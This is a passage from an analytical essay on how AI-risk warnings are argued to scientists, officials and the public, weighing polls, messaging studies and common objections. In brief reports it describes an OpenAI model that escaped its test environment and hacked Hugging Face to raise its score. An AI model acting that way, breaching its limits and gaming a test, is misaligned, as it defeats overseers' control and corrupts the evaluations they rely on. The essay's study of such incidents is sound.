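- **Unfamiliar settings:** it learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

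In both the vase and the paperclip factory examples, a machine pursues the goal it was given and ignores everything the goal leaves out. But a researcher can test the vase example by building a simulated room with a vase in it, trying out different designs and counting the breakages.

Precision also makes it easier to see exactly why a proposed solution fails, which would be hard to do with a story about paperclips. One idea is to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would also try to stop changes that other people make. Another is to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's possible actions can carry about what happens next, but this is a poor measure of impact. A button that is either pressed or not pressed carries at most one bit (log₂ 2 = 1), so a robot that could cut the power to a million homes with one button would hardly be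 penalised. If somebody in the room were writing down everything the robot did, its empowerment would be at a maximum, though its impact might be tiny.

The paper's categories still apply. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to raise its score on a test, an example of what the paper had called reward hacking ten years earlier.

Amodei and colleagues left out the claim that had originally worried people, to make the subject acceptable. A reader could agree with everything they wrote and conclude only that AI needs careful engineering. Someone who cites the paper may think extinction is likely, unlikely or absurd.

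The AI researcher's memoir describes a polite indifference that shows how large that gap was. Colleagues had dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy". By this account, Bengio moved fairly quickly from thinking the concern was nonsense to thinking a few people should work on it, though he still saw more pressing problems.

According to the memoir, the resistance arose because deep learning had only just started to work after years as an underdog, and its leaders did not want to hear that its success might be dangerous. That is plausible, but the author was already convinced of the danger and thought none of the critiques of Bostrom's book were very good, so the memoir probably isn't the best guide to the critics' reasons. The author says the next big change came from technology, when researchers saw the same problems in the large language models they were using.

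### A hundred experts and no recommendations

The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio chaired the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, which first came out in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly.

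Because of this breadth, officials can cite the document without joining a campaign. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to it. In exchange, the writers made no policy recommendations, and the text carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or any government. Loss of control is one of the eight risks it covers and takes up eight of its roughly 150 pages. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

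The second edition also covers less than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and leaves broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel. This makes the report easier to use for regulators of the most powerful models, but it also removes subjects that matter most to critics concerned with present harms.

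Review takes time, which is a problem when the subject changes every few months. The 2026 edition reported that AI could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. If "reliably" means METR's 80% standard, the record had passed three hours by May. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

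### Who built the field

Some critics think the field's scientific standing owes too much to a small group of funders. Shazeda Ahmed began studying AI safety with colleagues at Princeton in 2022. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed 2023) describes a "tightly networked" set of communities, most of whose members came from effective altruism and related movements. Someone might read Bostrom, join an online forum, get career advice from a non-profit in the same network and end up working at OpenAI. Funders also paid for prize competitions worth up to $1 million, some at ordinary computer science conferences.

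Newcomers from outside these movements still have to go through institutions that the movements shaped. Ahmed fears that one way of thinking will crowd out others, and that well-documented problems such as discriminatory hiring software will seem less urgent.

The events of 2015 support the description. Tallinn had co-founded CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credits him and the Future of Life Institute with funding the San Juan meeting. All three CSER founders signed the resulting letter. Musk spoke at the meeting, signed the letter and then paid for the research grants.

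But new fields often start with a few enthusiastic funders. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the early work in molecular biology, and one of its directors gave the subject its name. Knowing who paid for a claim doesn't tell us whether it is true. The memoir points out that people were working on the risk of extinction from AI before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in reply to the cruder charge that AI companies invented the fear to advertise their products. One commenter on Ahmed's essay expected newcomers from fields such as computer security to outnumber the founders soon.

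These replies do not refute Ahmed's best point. Funding affects which questions people study, and researchers who share funders, forums and employers are less independent of each other than their number suggests. The most useful spokespeople are therefore those who made their reputations before this money existed, such as Hinton and Bengio, and those who have never taken it.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

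Advocates who appeal to the public face a different problem, because most people will never read a technical paper. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times, so nobody could rate everything as important.

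Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worst, with extinction last.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance probably had little effect on the ranking of individual messages. The ranking of themes is much less reliable, because each theme had only three messages. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole theme. Respondents picked the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better. In a forced ranking, some message has to come last, even if every message persuades somebody.

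The paper's summary overstates the result. It ranks extinction last among the themes in every demographic group, but the detailed findings put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs seldom connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even jobs, the winning theme, may not produce many petitions.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risks, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They have an interest in finding that this kind of campaign can work. But they also say that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so their result went against the message that had persuaded them.

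Trippenbach and colleagues suggest campaigning on jobs and children to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that such a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots. It could also backfire, because a parent who signs a petition to protect children may feel tricked on learning that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction. Campaigners can avoid this by giving both reasons from the start.

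### One real incident

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of "dial tests" with groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script for the first round in July argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

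By the second round in August, more had come out about the Hugging Face breach, and the firm replaced the three executives with an account of what the model had done. Most participants hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

This is suggestive, but it is not an experiment, because the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. It also describes many of the arguments in the rival, optimistic script as weak, so the groups never heard a strong case for the other side.

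In the first round, participants supported all six policies that the firm tested, including government safety tests and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result may matter more to campaigners, because they may not need to convince people about extinction before seeking support for those policies.

Real systems also seem to have changed what advocates write about. LessWrong is a forum where people have argued about superintelligence since 2009. Researchers classified 884 of its posts on AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They labelled posts "abstract" if they dealt with future threats, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and "tangible" if they dealt with dangers from existing systems, such as criminals using them to write malware. The tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. A smaller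 shift in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4 four months later. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into two camps.

The researchers used software that compared each post with sample sentences of both kinds. In a check of 40 posts, it matched the researchers' agreed verdict 85% of the time. But at least one of the "tangible" sample sentences named ChatGPT. Posts written after ChatGPT's release would mention it more often, so they could look more tangible even if the worries in them were the same. The true shift may therefore be smaller than 11 points. Even on the published figures, about 60% of the posts were still abstract.

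A month after the August groups, Coxon's warning of extinction spread far beyond the usual audience. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, says it even reached a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology. Extinction came last in the Seismic test, but that test was about what would make people act, which a count of views can't show. It also took place nine months before the Hugging Face breach. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought the message was old but people had become more afraid.

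An arts reporter in the group chat asked Forlini what anyone was supposed to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't answered this. He had named no project to shut down or law to pass, and had published no emails or specific examples of the companies ignoring a danger. She thought his post was more likely to cause anxiety than change. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had made a similar complaint about talk of superintelligence. The journalist and the engineers both wanted specific cases, which suggests that concrete evidence can help with both audiences.

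### Believing it without ranking it

People can also accept the most alarming claim without giving it much priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

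| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to how voters ranked it. A campaign that raised the share of voters who believe this from 27% to 50% might therefore leave AI about as low on the list as before.

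"Don't care" in the headline is too strong. With only two choices, a voter who can't pay for rent or medical care may leave out something else that worries them a great deal.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks opinion on AI could change quickly once people feel its effects. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

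The September warnings did not put AI at the top of voters' concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led their priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. AI may still have risen from a low place on the list.

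### Sagan's eight weeks

Climate scientists faced a similar choice in 1983. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block the sun and freeze much of the land for months. Sagan was already famous for the television series *Cosmos*. On 30 October he described this "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine that reached more than 20 million homes. The journal *Science* published their paper on 23 December, almost eight weeks later.

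About a hundred scientists had examined the team's work at a private meeting that spring. But most other experts first heard the conclusion from the press, before they could read the calculations behind it.

Going public early got results. Politicians and reporters took up the idea at once, Congress held hearings, the American government paid for more research, and Soviet scientists ran their own models. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that this work had encouraged him to pursue disarmament, but it is hard to know how much weight to give his statement, since he also had economic reasons to cut weapons spending.

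It also made later corrections more damaging. The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". Scientists often revise early estimates, but Sagan had already told millions of people that the human species might die out. Opponents of disarmament could present the revision as proof that he had put politics before science. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests across southern Asia. The damage did not occur, and critics used the failed forecast against him too.

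The danger of nuclear winter may still have been real. Since 2007, researchers with better climate models have again found severe cooling after a large nuclear war, though experts disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

Trippenbach and colleagues think nuclear war was easier to campaign on than AI because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. Those memories explain why people feared the bomb, but nobody had lived through a nuclear winter. Sagan tied that unfamiliar danger to a weapon everyone knew existed. Critics could also rerun his calculation, and they corrected it within three years. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI would cause extinction, so an advocate who exaggerates that risk may go uncorrected for much longer.

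### When each route works

The scientific route suits claims that researchers can test on a small scale and requests that specialists or officials can grant, such as research funding, provided there is enough time for review. It works badly when the advocate has to leave out the main point to get a hearing. Someone who wants colleagues to take extinction seriously should ask them about it directly, because their interest in research problems about vases and cleaning robots won't show what they think about extinction.

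Seeking public attention makes more sense when elected politicians, rather than specialists, will make the decision. It works best with a real incident that reporters can check and a specific policy that people can support without accepting the whole argument. Hostile experts should be able to examine the evidence on the day the story breaks.

An advocate who wants to use both routes should publish the technical work first if time allows. If a danger is too urgent for that, the advocate can accompany the announcement with a short technical note on what the system did, under what conditions and how often. The popular version should include the same numbers and doubts as the technical one, even if it explains them more simply.

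A scientist can also assess the evidence in one text and call for action in another. Bengio chairs a report that makes no recommendations, and has separately signed demands for a pause and a prohibition. This lets him speak plainly without turning the report into advocacy. But readers who dislike his demands may trust the report less, so it helps that people who disagree with him also worked on it.

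## Replying to the main objections

Advocates meet the same objections whichever audience they choose. Some critics say talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Others say the warnings serve the companies that issue them. A third group expects AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. The oldest objection is that people have often predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong.

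Warnings about AI could distract from other problems, and the people giving them could be self-interested, even if AI is extremely dangerous. The objections about slow adoption and past false alarms do bear on how dangerous AI is.

### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the editors' complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year.

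These critics argue that warnings about transformative AI compete with present harms for limited time and money. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video needs the law to work now, but she has to compete for the committee's time with a Nobel laureate talking about the end of the world. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms already documented by researchers.

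*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that warnings of extinction draw concern away from problems such as biased software, and questions each step. One step is that the warnings increase hype and investment. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did attract money to AI, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone less concerned about biased software.

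Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts individual people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand. The first study (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, the second (May) 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

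The study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated each kind of outcome. The first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" it. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study asked all three questions. These are the effects of reading about extinction:

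| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
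| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of tests, which matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four tests would pass the usual 5% cut-off by luck.

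If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though after adjustment this narrowly missed the cut-off for statistical significance. Critics can fairly cite that result. But Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one, found a small change in the opposite direction. Its coefficient and unadjusted P-value (0.45) imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely.

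The article's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants read five headlines once, while the public has been reading such headlines for years. Ratings also don't make participants prioritise, because they can give everything ten out of ten. The first two studies also included rankings, which suit a question about priorities better, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

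Above all, the experiments can't show how legislators spend their time, what editors put on the front page or what foundations fund. The evidence on those questions is thin and mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed the scope of its second edition in the way critics fear, although it left bias and privacy to other bodies.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, used to believe the distraction argument. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he "was wrong" and had changed his mind more than a year before the Zurich article appeared. He thinks political coalitions haven't suffered either, and that the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz suspects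 that arguments about AI ethics have harmed AI safety efforts by making the word "safety" toxic in Trump's Washington. As one commenter points out, Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't cover harm in that direction.

To settle the institutional question, researchers could count hearings, news stories and grants by subject before and after 2023. They would have to decide whether distraction means that present harms get a smaller share of the attention or a smaller amount. If a newspaper goes from 100 stories about AI to 300, and its stories about present harms go from 80 to 150, their share falls from 80% to 50% while their number nearly doubles. Critics could fairly complain about the share, but the person in the video would still be better off.

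Efforts to reduce present harms and existential risk also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage existing AI systems do to society could make other existential risks worse. Where that is true, spending to reduce present harms also provides some protection against catastrophe.

### Warnings that pay

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins by contrasting the AI industry with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, a method other industries copied. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives instead pointed to a much larger danger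 in the future, which made discrimination and deepfakes look small and implied that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events. In 2021, the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI law. The Future of Life Institute, however, credits its pause letter with strengthening a draft of the same law. Both claims rest on little more than timing. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret agreement among executives is unlikely, and that they probably just noticed how well the story worked.

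The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports almost the opposite accusation from David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's science and technology council. He claims that Anthropic used "fear-mongering" to bring about state laws that damage start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called this "perplexing". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance had also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

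Sacks put the economic argument most clearly after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. He replied that Amodei's proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

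David Sacks's complaint is about which companies survive safety regulation, so pointing out that plenty of industries thrive despite it doesn't answer him. This common reply appears in the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Civil aviation, for example, thrives under safety regulation, but two companies make most of the world's large airliners.

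Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings help the companies avoid regulation, and Sacks thinks they bring regulation that the companies want. Someone who makes both charges can explain any outcome, by citing new laws as proof of regulatory capture and a lack of new laws as proof of distraction. The rules each company supports are more informative. A company trying to distract legislators should back rules for future systems and fight rules on discrimination. A company trying to shut out rivals should oppose exemptions for small developers. A sincere company should accept rules that would burden it more than its rivals.

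By that standard, Amodei's November proposal looks better than Sacks allows. It would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The company that gains most from AI-assisted research would lose most from the wait, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic gains a great deal. But if every company had to wait, rivals could also find it harder to overtake the leader. VandeHei and Allen point out that nothing has become law since Amodei's September essay, so the proposal has not yet put Anthropic at any disadvantage.

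The commercial explanation also doesn't fit many of the people who gave the warning. I. J. Good published his warning in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. Bengio had no AI company to promote, Hinton left his job at one, and Coxon gave up unvested shares. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", but Coxon's press plan doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the publicity.

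VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by six weeks. A company that was only advertising would have little reason to delay its product, although six weeks is not long.

Economists call alliances between believers and profiteers "Baptists and bootleggers". In 1983 Bruce Yandle pointed out that both groups supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competition. The bootleggers' profits aren't evidence about whether alcohol is harmful, but they are a good reason not to let bootleggers draft the law. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, takes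 much the same position. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), he compares regulators to referees and says that regulation "should never come from industry".

So the charge is strongest against the companies' drafting of rules, and advocates can concede that without giving up the warning. Exempting small developers would answer part of it, though small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue for damage. Constantin notes that the European Union's strict version is due to take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability works well for ordinary injuries, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, and it can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

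### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative to the advocates' view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) came out two weeks after "AI 2027". It compares AI with electricity, although people who know only the title often assume that it dismisses AI as hype. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two therefore accept that transformative AI is possible, but they deny that the transformation will be sudden, or that people will need drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs to stay in control of AI.

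*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. It divides progress into invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations changing how they work). Each has its own speed limits, and most benefits and harms arrive only when people use the technology, so capabilities can advance quickly while their effects take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, told readers that being disappointed by GPT-5 was no reason to adopt this view. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough would not be a reason to give it up.

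Critics also insist that deployment, which makes a capability available, is different from diffusion, which requires people to use it. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Nearly a year after "thinking" models (which reason at length before answering) reached ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

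The first example also shows that a barrier can be removed quickly. When OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Barriers in hospitals, courts and safety regulators are harder to remove through software changes.

Simple arithmetic supports much of their case. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, three of them in the laboratory. AI that did the laboratory work instantly would still leave seven years of trials and approvals, unless it shortened those too. The disagreement is largely about how much of the economy depends on similarly slow steps. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, grants that effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

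This argument about adoption applies mainly to the economy, as Kapoor and Narayanan made explicit in May 2026 on *AI as Normal Technology*, the blog that grew out of their essay. An attacker can use a new capability as soon as it appears, without waiting for an office to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on what society does to protect itself.

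Some critics would rather invest in resilience, by spreading defences across society, than try to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and hostile states can match the best models within months. These critics are most suspicious of measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. But they think that evaluating models before release, which advocates also want, could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

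The events of 2026 support some parts of this view and weaken others:

| What to watch | Expected if AI is normal | Evidence against | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and growth | Gradual change over decades | A sharp break within a few years | Average growth and unemployment below 5% in May |
| AI research inside the labs | Outside bottlenecks limit the gains | AI greatly speeds up its own development | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace |
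| Control of AI systems | Ordinary engineering is enough | Systems repeatedly defeat competent controls | An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face |

The economic figures come from the journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan summarise. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their view of the risks, which is a consistent position. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) went further in November, describing the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

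Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on research inside AI labs. In 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, but they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Their speed limits apply least in a lab, where the people who invent a tool can start using it immediately. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that its community was the first to face the question of how to adapt. He now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he doubts that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's later estimate makes such a discontinuity look less remote, but it doesn't refute him, because research can speed up inside a lab before society changes much. In October he was still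 defending the framework on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

One breach doesn't settle whether ordinary engineering is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation of the test environment would have prevented it, but that reply would no longer be credible after several more breaches of environments that independent experts had judged secure.

Anthropic disclosed another borderline case in November. Its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards intended to protect data for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. The attack had not yet hurt anyone, and defenders had started to respond, much as the essay recommends. Whether they will have time to replace the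 standards depends on how fast the attack improves.

Two predictions in the essay are easier to test. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It gives no deadline, but the forecasting claim could be tested by having AI models and teams of experienced forecasters predict the same hundred elections and comparing their Brier scores. If the models did clearly and repeatedly better, one of the essay's few precise claims would be wrong.

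### Earlier alarms that came to nothing

In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Many people share this suspicion because they remember earlier panics. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. In 2008 some people feared that a new particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in case people misused it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

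These examples can support a serious statistical argument. Before examining any particular alarm, one should ask how often similar alarms have come true, which is the base rate. If none has, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for the next one at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of past failures. After 20 false alarms, the chance is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%.

The hard part is deciding which alarms to count. Ehrlich was forecasting harvests, and almost no physicists shared the fear about the collider, whereas some of the founders of modern AI are worried about it. People also tend to forget the warnings that were right, because they become ordinary knowledge. Few now think of the warnings about asbestos or leaded petrol as "alarms", though industry resisted the early critics of both.

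Some predicted disasters did not happen because people acted on the warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering. The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Programmers repaired a huge amount of software beforehand, but countries that did much less also had few serious failures.

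Past warnings of human extinction can't be used to judge new ones, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored for the same reason. People can check warnings and forecasts of lesser disasters because there would be survivors.

The base-rate argument is stronger against confident dates and detailed stories. Herbert Simon and Vernor Vinge both set deadlines for AI that have passed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology were "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. They also say AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people expected. An advocate whose argument depends on how voters or governments will react should therefore be much less confident than one predicting a test score.

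But harms that most observers didn't predict also occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot that constantly agrees with its user seems to feed delusions. Past wrong predictions are a reason to distrust the next prediction, but not a reason to think that the technology is safe.

A low base rate is also only a starting point. If a piece of evidence is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, it would raise a probability of 1 in 22 to 19%. Critics who cite the base rate should therefore also look at the evidence from current systems, and advocates have to show that the evidence they cite is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

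Even a 4.5% chance of disaster may be too high to ignore. The principle behind *Big bang, low bar* is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely disregard it. On a simple calculation, a precaution that removes a 4.5% risk is worth taking if it costs less than 4.5% of the loss. So an alarm that is probably false can still deserve a response, but this doesn't justify every response, because precautions can do harm too. Fear of nuclear accidents, for example, led some countries to close reactors and burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

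### Answering the objection someone made

An exchange about Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction shows how a good-faith reply can miss the argument it is answering. Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible Brier score, so there was no reason to think humans were near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had devoted a section of their essay to rejecting the idea that biology sets the limit. They think people forecast well because of their training and tools, which can include AI. Alexander's reply would be a good one to someone who thought evolution had perfected the brain, but after reading it several times, Narayanan and Kapoor still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed. He could have avoided this by first sending them a summary of their argument and asking whether they accepted it.

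Conceding a point shows that a critic is weighing the evidence and not just defending a side. Narayanan publicly gave up the distraction argument and kept his other objections. Mowshowitz disliked Hoes's description of extinction risk as "sci-fi doom" but accepted her finding, which he called "rather definitive". Three experiments on individual opinion can't support a claim that strong, and favourable evidence needs as much scrutiny as any other.

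It is also useful for people on both sides to say what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor did so when they named recursive self-improvement. For the four objections, reasonable choices might be:

| Objection | Should move an advocate | Should move a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Hearings and grants on present harms fell where talk of extinction grew | They held steady or rose in the same places |
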